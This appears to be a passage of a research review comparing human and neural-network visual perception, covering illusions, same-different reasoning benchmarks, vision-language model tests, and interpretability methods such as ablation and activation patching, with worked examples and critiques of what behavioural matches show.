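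A grey patch looks darker on a light background than on a dark one. This brightness illusion gives a cleaner test because blurring predicts the opposite. If the patch has a brightness of 50 and the backgrounds are 90 and 10, blurring that mixes in 20 per cent of the background gives 58 on the light background and 42 on the dark one. A filter that subtracts 20 per cent of the background gives 32 and 48, which matches the direction of the human illusion. So a network that shows this illusion is doing more than blurring, but it may only be comparing each patch with its surroundings.

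Published results on brightness illusions fit this simple account. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) summarises findings that convolutional filters adapted to natural images reproduce these illusions, and that networks trained to rebuild pictures from their edges reproduce illusions in which colour seems to fill a surface. Neither the filters nor the networks have to name objects. Human vision may use similar filters, so an illusion with a simple cause in a network could have the same cause in people. To test this, researchers need to vary the figure and compare how the illusion changes in people and in networks. For example, averaging predicts that the Müller-Lyer illusion keeps growing as the outward fins get longer.

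### Ambiguous pictures

An ambiguous picture has no correct answer, so researchers can compare where people and networks switch from one interpretation to the other. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 300 pictures from mixtures of the embeddings for "a duck" and "a rabbit". The share of rabbit, α, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They tested eight ordinary ImageNet classifiers on these pictures.

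People chose "duck" or "rabbit" for each picture. For the classifiers, the researchers added up the probabilities of all rabbit labels and all duck labels and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. They then fitted the same curve to both:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α_0))).

Here α_0 is the mixture at which both answers are equally likely, and β measures how sharply the answers change around it. The bias is α_0 − 0.5. A classifier that switched at a mixture of 0.42 would have a bias of −0.08, meaning it favours "rabbit".

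People switched close to the middle of the range, whereas the classifiers favoured "rabbit". Most classifiers also switched more sharply than people did. Transformers and convolutional networks behaved similarly, which suggests architecture is not the main cause. With mixtures of elephant and rabbit, the classifiers were again more biased than people, but less so than before.

The middle of the range depends on the model that produced the word embeddings, so it is not a neutral point, and only the difference between people and classifiers is informative. The rescaling can also exaggerate a weak preference. If a classifier gives rabbits a probability of 0.02 and ducks 0.01, and spreads the remaining 0.97 over other labels, the rescaled answer is 67 per cent "rabbit". The restricted labels in the cue-conflict experiments caused a similar problem. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the bias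 comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated pictures.

### Similarity between faces

Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, used a computer model of the human face to vary shape and surface texture separately. People saw a target face and chose which of two other faces was more similar to it. For a feed-forward network trained to recognise faces, the choice was the face that produced activations more strongly correlated with the target's.

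When all the faces were seen from the front, people matched by shape on 70.1 per cent of trials and the network on 60.4 per cent. When the alternatives were turned by 22.5 degrees, the figures were 60.07 and 58.3 per cent. These percentages depend on how large the researchers made the differences in shape and texture, so they do not measure a general preference. The correlation between the human and network shape biases is more informative. It was 0.51 for front views and 0.46 for turned faces, so either bias accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The evidence comes from a conference abstract on a single network.

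### Generators instead of classifiers

Fukiage tested the Thatcher effect in 25 models that generate images or video. These are no longer feed-forward classifiers. They have no labels, and most learned to remove noise from pictures. The readout is therefore different too. The researcher adds noise to a picture, measures the model's error in predicting what to remove, and averages this error over many noise levels and repetitions (2,000 predictions per picture for the image models). A picture unlike those the model learned from should give a larger error. The score for a pair is

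error(altered picture) − error(original picture).

The test used 140 faces, upright and inverted, and 143 people rated how natural each picture looked. In the leading models, as in people, flipping the eyes and mouth had a far larger effect in upright faces. The best model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.84 across both orientations combined, so part of the correlation may reflect only the large difference between upright and inverted faces.

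Fukiage also altered shadows, reflections and the direction of light in 288 pairs of computer-generated scenes. The highest correlation for these scenes was 0.64. People noticed small mismatches in the colour of a reflection, but the models' scores went down for these mismatches.

The best generators matched the ratings better than 12 image-recognition and image-text networks, including a ResNet-50. But the score for those networks was the distance between the two embeddings, which measures how much a picture changed but not which version looks less natural.

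## Same–different judgements and visual reasoning

In a same–different task, the network itself has to compare two objects, whereas in the similarity experiments the researcher compared embeddings that the network had produced. The network usually receives one picture containing both objects and must classify them as "same" or "different".

Sameness is a relation between objects. Two blue triangles are the same and so are two red circles, although the pairs have no colour or shape in common. The psychologist Guillermo Puebla said in Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021), "Once you grasp a relation, you can apply it to whatever comes to you." Researchers count a network's correct answer as visual reasoning only if the network would apply the relation whatever the objects looked like.

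*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains how same–different judgement differs from ordinary classification. A network can label a cat from a description of its features, but to judge sameness it has to describe each object and then compare the descriptions. No single feature is evidence for either answer. However, a network can also do well by learning patterns that happen to separate the training pictures. Only pictures unlike those in training can distinguish the two strategies, so what a test can show depends largely on which pictures are held out.

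### The synthetic visual reasoning test

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the synthetic visual reasoning test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems. Each picture is 128 by 128 pixels and shows the outlines of random closed shapes. In each problem, a rule divides the pictures into two categories. In problem 1, the two shapes are identical in one category and different in the other. In problem 9, the largest of three shapes lies between the other two in one category but not in the other. A program draws new shapes for every picture, so remembering individual shapes doesn't help.

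Twenty people tried all 23 problems. They saw one picture at a time, chose a category and learned whether they were right, while the earlier pictures stayed on the screen in their correct categories. They passed a problem if they gave seven correct answers in a row and failed it if they hadn't done so after 35 pictures. They found the rule in 397 of 460 attempts, after an average of about six pictures.

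The computer programs were not neural networks. The better one combined many simple measurements of the image. With ten examples per category it performed at chance, and with 10,000 its error rate was below 10 per cent on 11 of the 23 problems.

Some of these successes had little to do with the rule. In problem 8, a small shape lies inside a large one in the first category and outside it in the second. The black pixels are more spread out when the shapes are apart. Fleuret and colleagues found that a single measure of this spread gave the right answer 91 per cent of the time. They also warned against drawing conclusions about natural human vision, since people might do worse with brief displays or without training in logical reasoning.

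### Why "same" was harder than "inside"

In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine small convolutional networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, from random weights on each SVRT problem. The networks learned many of the problems about position, such as "inside" or "next to", but did worse on every problem that involved sameness. In problem 20, one shape is a mirror image of the other. People needed about six examples to learn it, whereas the best network was not clearly above chance after a million.

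The SVRT problems differ in their pictures as well as their rules, so some might be hard because of their pictures rather than their rules. Ricci and colleagues therefore built a second test that uses the same pictures for both kinds of problem. Each picture contains small square patterns of black and white pixels on a blank background. One set of labels records whether two patterns are identical, and the other whether the patterns lie side by side or one above the other.

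For every combination of picture size, pattern size and number of patterns, the researchers trained a network from ten different sets of starting weights on 20 million pictures. The network learned immediately in every run with the position labels, but more than half of the runs with the same–different labels never got above chance when the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide.

Larger patterns, however, did not make the task harder. A 3 by 3 pattern has 2^9 = 512 possible versions and a 7 by 7 pattern has 2^49, or about 563 trillion, so the network can't have been memorising patterns. Ricci and colleagues suggest that it learned "subtraction templates", which subtract one region of the picture from another at a fixed offset, so that identical patterns cancel out. Each template works for any pattern but only at one offset. Two 4 by 4 patterns can have 113^2 = 12,769 offsets in a picture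 60 pixels wide and 353^2 = 124,609 in one 180 pixels wide, so the larger picture needs about ten times as many templates.

The template explanation is a hypothesis based on which settings were hard to learn. If it is right, these networks did compute a kind of sameness, but separately for each arrangement.

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, argued that feed-forward networks have difficulty with abstract visual relations. In their experiments, a network that received the two shapes through separate channels learned the same–different task easily, which suggested that much of the difficulty lay in separating the objects. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* confirmed that sameness is harder than spatial relations for convolutional networks, and found that people's brain signals also differ between the two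 kinds of problem.

Network depth turned out to matter a great deal. Funke and colleagues showed that a ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and no feedback, can do the SVRT same–different task. According to *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*, ResNets exceed 99 per cent on problem 1, while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance. But the same program generated the training and test pictures in these experiments, so the networks were tested on new shapes drawn in a familiar style.

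### New kinds of drawing

Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, also tested networks on styles of drawing left out of training. They further trained ten copies of a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, on 28,000 pictures from problem 1. They then tested them on new pictures from problem 1 and on nine new sets that followed the same rule but looked different.

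The score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a random "same" picture a higher probability of being "same" than it gives a random "different" picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off between the two answers, so a network's score doesn't fall if the new pictures merely require a different cut-off.

| Test pictures | AUC |
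|---|---|
| New shapes in the original style | above 0.9 |
| Irregular, regular or open polygons | 0.8 or more |
| Lines two pixels wide instead of one | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| One shape a scrambled version of the other | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Coloured lines | 0.7 or less |
| Filled shapes | 0.7 or less |
| Bent lines | 0.7 or less |
| Arrows | 0.7 or less |

The results for wider and coloured lines are the most surprising, because both objects in a picture change in the same way and identical objects remain identical. An invented example shows how a network could still fail. Suppose it has detectors for short pieces of thin black line and adds up the differences between their responses to the two shapes. Identical shapes still produce small differences, because they fall differently on the network's pooling grid. The totals are 2, 6 and 10 for three identical pairs, and 40, 60 and 80 for three different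 pairs. Training sets the cut-off at 25, and the network classifies all six pairs correctly.

If the lines are now two pixels wide, the detectors respond weakly and less reliably, so the identical pairs give totals of 4, 8 and 10 and the different pairs give 7, 11 and 15. All six totals are below 25, so the network classifies every pair as "same". Lowering the cut-off would reduce the errors but not eliminate them. Of the nine ways to match an identical pair with a different one, the identical pair has the smaller total in seven, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Yellow lines could weaken the responses of detectors for black lines in the same way. Such a network measures how much familiar local features overlap, which is a reliable guide to sameness only when the images contain those features.

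The actual networks made errors of this kind in a later experiment. Puebla and Bowers trained them on all ten sets and tested them on four new ones. AUC was 0.7 to 0.8 for rectangles and 0.7 or less for the others, mainly because the networks gave different objects a high probability of being "same". One new set differed from a training set only by a horizontal line added to each shape. These errors are hard to reconcile with a general rule for sameness, though they don't prove that the networks measured feature overlap.

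In the same experiment, the networks also judged whether the lower object was to the left or right of the upper one. They did so almost perfectly in the new styles, so the pictures were not simply unreadable to them. Giving each object its own channel, as Kim, Ricci and Serre had done, raised some scores considerably, but some failures remained.

Nautilus reported that a change such as doubling the line width often took a network from near-perfect performance to barely above chance. The 2022 paper reports a smaller drop for line width. The arrows and bent lines are stronger evidence, because the "different" objects in those tests contain much the same parts in another arrangement, and a system that compares parts but ignores how they are arranged would confuse them.

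### Pretrained networks that did generalise

Puebla and Bowers concluded that same–different relations were beyond the convolutional networks of the time. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of initial weights. They compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, starting each from random weights, ImageNet training or CLIP training, which matches images to captions.

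The researchers made four sets of pictures, using squiggles like those in SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. Each set had 1,600 objects, with 1,200 used in training and 100 kept for the final test. They trained every network further on 6,400 pictures from one set, adjusting all its weights, and then tested it on new objects from all four sets. Two objects counted as the same only if they matched pixel for pixel. The table gives the CLIP transformer's median percentage of correct answers over five training runs.

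| Further training on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The bottom row shows that an easy test can be misleading. The network trained on photographs was perfect on new photographs and nearly perfect on coloured shapes, but did no better than guessing on squiggles. The network trained on squiggles did well on everything.

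Colour and texture explain much of the difference. Tartaglini and colleagues tested the transformers on pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes. After training on coloured shapes, the CLIP transformer called 89 per cent of these pairs "same". After training on plain grey shapes, it called only 2 per cent "same". Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, so a network trained on them has to use shape.

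A harder test used 1,024 realistic computer-generated scenes with two solid objects on a table. Lighting and rotation varied, so identical objects no longer matched pixel for pixel. The CLIP transformers still scored 80 to 90 per cent without further training, and no other combination of architecture and earlier training did so consistently. The scenes used only 16 objects, which also varied in colour and texture, so the networks could have distinguished some pairs without relying on shape.

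The medians also don't show that one of the five squiggle-trained transformers generalised much worse than the others. The new styles were absent from the further training, but CLIP had already learned from 400 million captioned images, some of which may have resembled the test pictures. Simple decoders could read the right answer from the CLIP transformer's embeddings before the further training in 80 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the set, so much of the necessary information was already there. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the variety of the images, their number, or captions with words such as "same" and "two of" could be responsible. They note that infants need fewer than ten examples to generalise the relation.

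These results refute the broad claim that a feed-forward network cannot apply same–different judgements to a new style of drawing. Even the convolutional CLIP network scored between 82 and 87 per cent on the other three sets after training on squiggles. But two random squiggles or photographs rarely consist of the same parts in a different order, so the four sets do not replace Puebla and Bowers's arrows. Testing a CLIP transformer on those arrows would better show whether it compares whole shapes, although a 2024 study of the internal stages of such transformers did find direct comparisons between whole objects.

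Convolutional networks may also need a different kind of training. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports success with meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

### Models that take written instructions

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into embeddings, and the language model uses these and a written instruction to produce an answer. Researchers can therefore ask the model the same question they ask human volunteers, without training it for the task or inventing a readout. But the answer may depend on how the question is worded, and a wrong answer may come from either the encoder or the language model.

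*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave 51 tests to three models between August and November 2024. Of these, 29 came from collections that clinicians and researchers use to assess vision, and 22 from the MindSet toolbox of Biscione and colleagues. The tasks included naming an object, judging whether two lines were the same length, and choosing which shape matched a target.

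Clinicians usually call a result impaired if it lies more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. The study applied this rule to the 50 tests that had the necessary human data.

| Model, tested August–November 2024 | Impaired | More than two standard deviations above people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 18 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16 | 2 |

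All three named clearly drawn objects as well as people or better, but had trouble with line lengths, circle sizes and overlapping figures. For example, they named letters about as well as people, but did much worse when the same letters overlapped.

The number of impairments is imprecise, partly because one of the clinical collections has only five pictures per test. If healthy adults average 96 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points (invented figures), the limit, two standard deviations lower, is 88 per cent. A model that gets one of the five pictures wrong scores 80 per cent and counts as impaired. Most of the naming tasks were in the object-recognition group, so the models' advantage there may partly reflect skill at naming. The scores describe systems from late 2024, not current ones.

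*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) attributes differences between vision-language models (VLMs) and people to the models' trouble with serial processing, which means handling visual information one step at a time. Its tasks include finding the odd shape among six and judging whether two objects are rotated copies or mirror images. The odd-shape task has one instruction to give only the answer and another to analyse the relations between the parts first. A model that succeeds only with the second instruction must have received enough visual information both times.

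Models also scored low in a more recent test (Bingham 2026, in *TRACE*), in which six off-the-shelf models had to pick out which of 12 tangram silhouettes a written description referred to. They were right in 15 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with about 77 to 80 per cent for people and 8.3 per cent for guessing. The task requires linking words to unfamiliar shapes, so the scores alone cannot show which part of a model is at fault.

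### Locating the failure

The most direct check is to train a decoder on the encoder's output. If the decoder can identify the longer line and the full model cannot, the information was lost after the encoder. The 2025 clinical study cites work that found this in open models. Their encoders represented simple geometric relations well enough, but the language part could not use them without further training. If the decoder also fails, the encoder may lack the information, or the decoder may be too simple to extract it.

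Researchers can also describe the picture in words and ask the same question. A model that answers correctly from "the left line is 40 pixels long and the right line is 50" but fails on the picture has trouble extracting or using the visual information. If it fails on the text too, better vision alone would not fix the problem.

Some tasks are designed so that one part of the model cannot make the comparison. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) gives a model two pictures, marks one shape in the first and asks which of four shapes in the second is the same. All four shapes appear in both pictures, so the model cannot answer just by picking the familiar one. The researchers found that changing the first picture given to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, did not change the encoder's output for the second. The encoder processes each picture separately, so only the language model can compare them. The language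 model may still fail because the encoder has left out details of the shapes. The task therefore comes in two versions, one with random squiggles and one with shapes that have names. A model that can match the named shapes but not the squiggles may be comparing words.

Testing an encoder alone again requires a readout, which carries the usual risks. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tests whether models can identify which of four views of a scene contradicts the other three. For encoders without a language model, the researchers took the view whose embedding had the lowest average cosine similarity to the others as the answer. Nine CLIP encoders scored between 19.0 and 21.7 per cent on 1,000 questions, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On the questions labelled "swap", they scored between 5.0 and 9.9 per cent.

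Scores so far below chance mean that one of the consistent views was usually less similar to the rest than the contradictory view was. This is a good reason not to use overall similarity for this question, but it is weak evidence about what the encoders represent, because an embedding could record where every object is and still change more with the camera angle than with the position of one chair.

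*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the steps by using the same simple shapes on a 3 by 3 grid for three questions: what a shape is, where it is, and how it is positioned relative to a second shape in the centre. For the third question, paired pictures differ only in the position of the outer shape. If a model names and locates the shapes correctly but gets their relation wrong, a lack of basic visual information is not the cause. Such work mostly needs open models, because the makers of commercial ones do not give researchers access to the encoder's output.

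## Finding the internal cause of a perceptual effect

Researchers with access to a network's activations can also try to find the part of the network that produces a perceptual effect. Ritter and colleagues noted that behavioural methods often leave the mechanism unexplained, and most of the experiments so far have this limitation.

### Showing, decoding and causing

The claim that a network has a human-like effect can mean several things. The network may show the effect in its answers or in the distances between its embeddings. A decoder may be able to read the relevant information from one of the network's layers. Or a particular part of the network may produce the effect, in which case changing that part should change the effect.

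A decoder can recover information that the network hardly uses. AlexNet mostly classifies cue-conflict images by texture. But in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, decoders trained on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape in these images more accurately (77.9 per cent) than the texture (65.6 per cent). Accuracy for shape then fell through the fully connected layers, so the last stages of the network apparently discard much of the shape information.

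An invented example shows why better decoding would not solve the problem. Suppose unit A determines the network's answer, and unit B always has the same activation as A but no connection to the output. A decoder reads the answer equally well from either unit. Researchers can tell the two apart only by holding each at a fixed value in turn and seeing that only fixing A changes the network's answers.

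The same applies to maps of a transformer's attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers first treated these maps as explanations, and later as hypotheses that must be tested by intervention. The training controls for closure were also interventions, but they changed the whole network, so they could not isolate the effect of any one part.

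### Removing, replacing and scaling

The most common intervention is ablation, which disables part of the network to see what it can no longer do. The simplest version sets that part's activations to zero. But if a unit's activation normally lies between 8 and 12, later layers have never received a zero from it, and the network may fail for that reason alone. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of these methods, warns that zeroing often gives noisy results and describes mean ablation, which uses the unit's average activation instead. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids zeros by inserting the same unit's activation for a different input.

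Patching means inserting activations from another input. According to *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), it tests whether a part is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the part is necessary for it. The results can differ because a network may have two ways to produce the same behaviour. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), zeroing three components of the vision-language model Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers about relations to chance. The damaged model was still 100 per cent accurate when it reasoned step by step in words, so the three components were necessary for direct answers but not for solving the task.

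How strongly a unit responds to something poorly predicts the effect of ablating it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that units that responded selectively to one category were about as likely to matter for a network's accuracy as units with no clear preference.

### Triangles and darts

In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner looked for the source of BEiT's preference for convex figures. BEiT is a transformer trained to fill in hidden patches of a picture by choosing from a fixed set of small visual patterns.

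The researchers made 10,000 black-and-white pictures of darts (four-sided shapes with a notch in one side), varying their position, size, orientation and angles. They then hid the image patches covering the notch. BEiT usually filled the gap with black, which turned the dart into a convex triangle, rather than with white, which would have kept the notch.

To find out where this preference came from, Arnold and Gröbner examined BEiT's attention heads, which mix information between patches. The network adds each head's result to a running total for the patch, to which every layer contributes. BEiT calculates its final scores from this total, so researchers can estimate how much each head adds directly to the score for either completion. This is called attribution:

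attribution = amount added to the black patterns' score − amount added to the white patterns' score.

For example, suppose an early head contributes 0.1, one late head 0.9 and another −0.6. The sum is 0.4, which favours black and therefore the triangle.

In BEiT, the running total favoured neither completion until the last layer, where it shifted towards the triangle by an amount that varied widely between darts. Most early heads contributed almost nothing, but L0H9, a head in the first layer, made a small, consistent contribution towards the triangle. Several later heads contributed much more, some of them towards the dart.

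Attribution is only a measurement, so the researchers tested L0H9 by activation scaling, which multiplies a head's output by a chosen number. A factor of 1 leaves the head unchanged and a factor of 0 removes it. BEiT's probabilities for the hidden patches were originally closer to the ideal triangle than to the ideal dart. Scaling the head by 0.3 brought them closer to the dart than to the triangle, and example reconstructions showed the notch.

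This is evidence that L0H9 influences the completion, and it also shows that attribution can miss a head's indirect effects. In the invented example, scaling the early head to 0.3 would reduce its contribution from 0.1 to 0.03 and the total from 0.4 to 0.33, which still favours the triangle. A head with such a small direct contribution must have most of its effect by changing what later layers do. Arnold and Gröbner likewise describe L0H9 as a seed that later heads build on. Measuring the later heads' contributions again after scaling L0H9 would test this.

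It is less certain that L0H9 is specifically a convexity head. The convex completion is always black in these pictures, so a head that favours black would give the same results. Testing white darts on a black background would separate the two explanations. The researchers also tried several heads, with 41 factors between −2 and 2, but report the shift only for L0H9. Comparing L0H9 with randomly chosen heads would show how unusual the shift is. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one architecture and only synthetic shapes.

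### Comparing objects in stages

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied how vision transformers make same–different judgements. In the simpler task, the network saw two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and had to decide whether they matched in both shape and colour. In the harder task, it saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs showed the same relation. The answer was "same" if both pairs matched or if neither did. Children under six find this kind of task difficult. After further training, transformers initialised from CLIP or DINOv2 got at least 97 per cent right on both tasks.

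The researchers first measured which parts of the image the attention heads attended to in 1,000 pictures. In the first six layers of the CLIP transformer, the patches of an object mostly attended to other patches of the same object. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked around layer 5 or 6, and in the harder task, attention between the pairs peaked after that. This suggests a perceptual stage that describes each object, followed by a relational stage that compares the descriptions. A transformer trained from random weights on the simpler task did not show this sequence.

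Lepori and colleagues tested the perceptual stage by patching one property at a time. For example, the network might classify a picture of a red square and a blue square as "different". The researchers run the network on another picture containing a red object, copy only the part of the activations that encodes its colour, and insert it in place of the blue square's colour. If the network now outputs "same", it must be using that part to compare colours. The swap worked for colour and shape in the early layers, but from layer 5 onwards it succeeded no more often than chance.

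A program has to search for the part of the embedding that encodes colour, and it selects whatever makes the swap succeed. Critics have pointed out that such a search can find directions that the network does not normally use. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and ran a control experiment that supported their interpretation.

They also replaced the colours or shapes of both objects with artificial activations, to test whether the network's comparison depends on familiar objects. The comparison worked well when they added together the activations for two real colours or shapes, less well when they blended them, and not at all when they used random numbers. The network had therefore learned more than a list of known objects, but its comparison was not fully abstract.

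The difference between decoding the network's judgment and changing it was clearest in the harder task. A decoder could tell from the activations whether a pair was "same" or "different", with almost perfect accuracy from layer 5 to the end of the network. The researchers then took the direction for "different" from the decoder's weights, added it to the activations for a matching pair, and checked whether the network now treated the pair as mismatched. This worked reliably at layer 5 but rarely in deeper layers, although the decoder was just as accurate there. Adding the direction for "same" to a pair that already matched had little effect, as expected.

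The network may have already passed the result to other patches by the deeper layers, leaving behind a copy that can still be read but no longer affects the output. Lepori and colleagues suggest that background patches take over some of the processing. But a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the change may have been too small or in the wrong direction.

Finally, they trained transformers from random weights with two extra training goals. One rewarded encoding shape and colour separately, and the other rewarded attention within objects first and between objects later. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new pictures.

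| Extra goal | Two objects | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 50.1 |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6 | 54.4 |
| Attention in stages | 93.9 | 50.1 |
| Both | not reported | 94.1 |

Training with either goal was enough for the simple task, but the harder task required both. The network trained with both goals scored 77.4 per cent on pairs that included unseen combinations of shape and colour. These results show that the two stages can help a network learn the task, but the patching experiments are better evidence that the CLIP transformer uses them.

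### Heads and signals behind grouping

Tartaglini and Lepori scored each attention head by dividing the attention it gave a smoothly continuing patch by the attention it gave the same patch after rotation. They then ablated the heads they had found to follow smooth outlines. Each head's scores were fairly consistent across blobs, open curves and ImageNet objects, with an average correlation of 0.66.

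The researchers replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads with their averages, then tested whether a decoder could still tell if two patches lay on the same blob. Each of the seven transformers had a layer where accuracy fell more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. The difference was usually larger than when they did the same to random heads in the same layers. They call the results "positive, but somewhat preliminary". Choosing the layer with the clearest result makes a positive finding more likely. Because they measured the decoder's accuracy, the experiment shows that these heads help put grouping information into the embeddings, but not that the network uses it.

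Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested how changing a network's internal information about objects affects its performance on a task. Their decoder used the embeddings of two patches of a photograph to judge whether the patches belonged to the same object. With a DINOv2 transformer, it was right 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for always answering "different". They then shuffled the part of each embedding that the decoder relied on among the patches. The network's score for marking out individual objects, based on overlap with the true regions, fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. Moving this part towards the average for the correct object instead raised the score to 37.0 per cent.

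The researchers say they have not established a causal link between the signal and performance, although this result looks like evidence of one. Their method assumes that the decoder cleanly separates information about grouping from everything else. If the shuffled part also carried information about texture or position, losing that information could explain some of the drop. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) has since found that the signal weakens as two patches of the same object get farther apart, and names a causal account as the clearest next step.

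### Units for number and shape

Researchers have also reported units in object-recognition networks that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) rejected this claim after testing with larger samples of pictures. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) again found such units, which made up 7.7 per cent of one layer in an untrained AlexNet and 5.7 per cent in a trained one. Decoders for the two networks were almost equally good at choosing the picture with more dots, and were correct 84.5 and 85.4 per cent of the time.

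The trained and untrained networks performed differently on a test adapted from research with children. The decoder had to choose the picture with the higher proportion of white dots when the other picture had more white dots in total. For example, it had to choose a picture with three white dots out of four over one with five out of ten. The untrained network scored 49.9 per cent, which is chance, and the trained network scored 60.6 per cent.

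Cho and colleagues suspected that training had separated the directions in the embedding that encode number and proportion. To test this, they edited the activations of 12 trained networks. Widening the angle between the two sets of directions hardly changed how accurately decoders read either quantity, but removing the directions for one quantity then did less damage to the decoding of the other. Two quantities can therefore both be easy to decode even though they share part of their encoding. The edited activations went only to decoders, so the experiment does not show how the networks themselves use number.

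Some studies have removed units linked to shape. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) found that pictures generated without a network's strongest activations lost much of their structure and kept mainly texture. In *Shape or Texture* (2021), removing units that carried shape information impaired shape recognition more in a network trained on repainted photographs than in an ordinary network.

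But a change that affects one measure of shape may not affect another. Doshi and colleagues found that some methods, such as keeping only the strongest activations, raise shape bias without helping networks recognise visual anagrams. Cutting off long-range attention, which greatly lowered DINOv2's anagram score, had less effect on a transformer that already scored poorly. A low score can't fall as far, so the researchers also compared each network's summary embedding before and after the change.

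### What psychology contributes to the search

These experiments depend on psychology for a precise effect to explain. "Shape" is too vague to trace through a network, but a preference for filling a notch gives researchers two possible answers to follow from layer to layer. Tartaglini and Lepori also needed controlled pictures to separate continuity from the content of a patch, and Lepori and colleagues needed them to swap a colour without changing a shape.

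Psychology cannot show where in a network the cause is or how it works. Experiments show that people tend to see convex regions as figures, but they give no reason to expect an important attention head in BEiT's first layer. Another transformer with the same bias might produce it in its last layers, or through many heads that each have a small effect. Researchers would have to repeat the intervention on that network to find out.

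## What a match or mismatch with humans shows

Researchers can switch off part of a network, such as an attention head, but not part of a healthy volunteer's brain, so claims that people and networks process pictures alike or differently rest mostly on behaviour. It takes further assumptions to conclude from a match that they share a process, or from a mismatch that the network lacks an ability, though researchers often draw these conclusions.

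### From a shared effect to a shared process

The argument from a match has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People show a certain effect.
2. They show it because of a certain process.
3. The network shows the same effect.
4. Therefore the network has the same process.

The premise that humans show the effect is usually the safest, because psychologists have repeated the classic experiments many times, but the size of the effect can depend on details such as the silhouette icons that participants clicked in the cue-conflict experiment. The premise about how humans produce the effect is often much weaker. For example, specialists still disagree about whether closure in the brain depends on feedback. Whether a network shows an effect can also depend on the test. ResNet-50 showed no closure effect with triangle corners but a strong one with square corners.

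Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion can be false, because a different process may produce the same effect. Funke and colleagues give the example of the rotating snakes illusion, in which a still picture appears to turn. Watanabe and colleagues reported in 2018 that an artificial network reproduced it. But in people the illusion requires small eye movements or blinks, and nothing in the network imitates these, so Funke and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms must be different.

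A match is still some evidence of a shared process. How much depends on how often the effect would appear without that process. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a network has the process, and that a network with the process would show the effect 90 per cent of the time. If q is the chance that a network without the process shows the effect anyway, then after a match

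P(process) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × q).

The probability rises from 0.20 to only 0.27 if q = 0.6, but to 0.82 if q = 0.05. Controls such as untrained networks and scrambled training pictures help researchers judge q. q is probably high for mirror confusion, which is why Bowers's group gave that match little weight.

### From failure to a missing ability

In the argument from a failure, people with a certain ability succeed at a task, the network fails, and the researcher concludes that the network lacks the ability. This assumes that anything with the ability would succeed at this version of the task.

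Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, questions the assumption using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers show them objects, they stare longer at those floating in the air than at those resting on a surface, as if surprised. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

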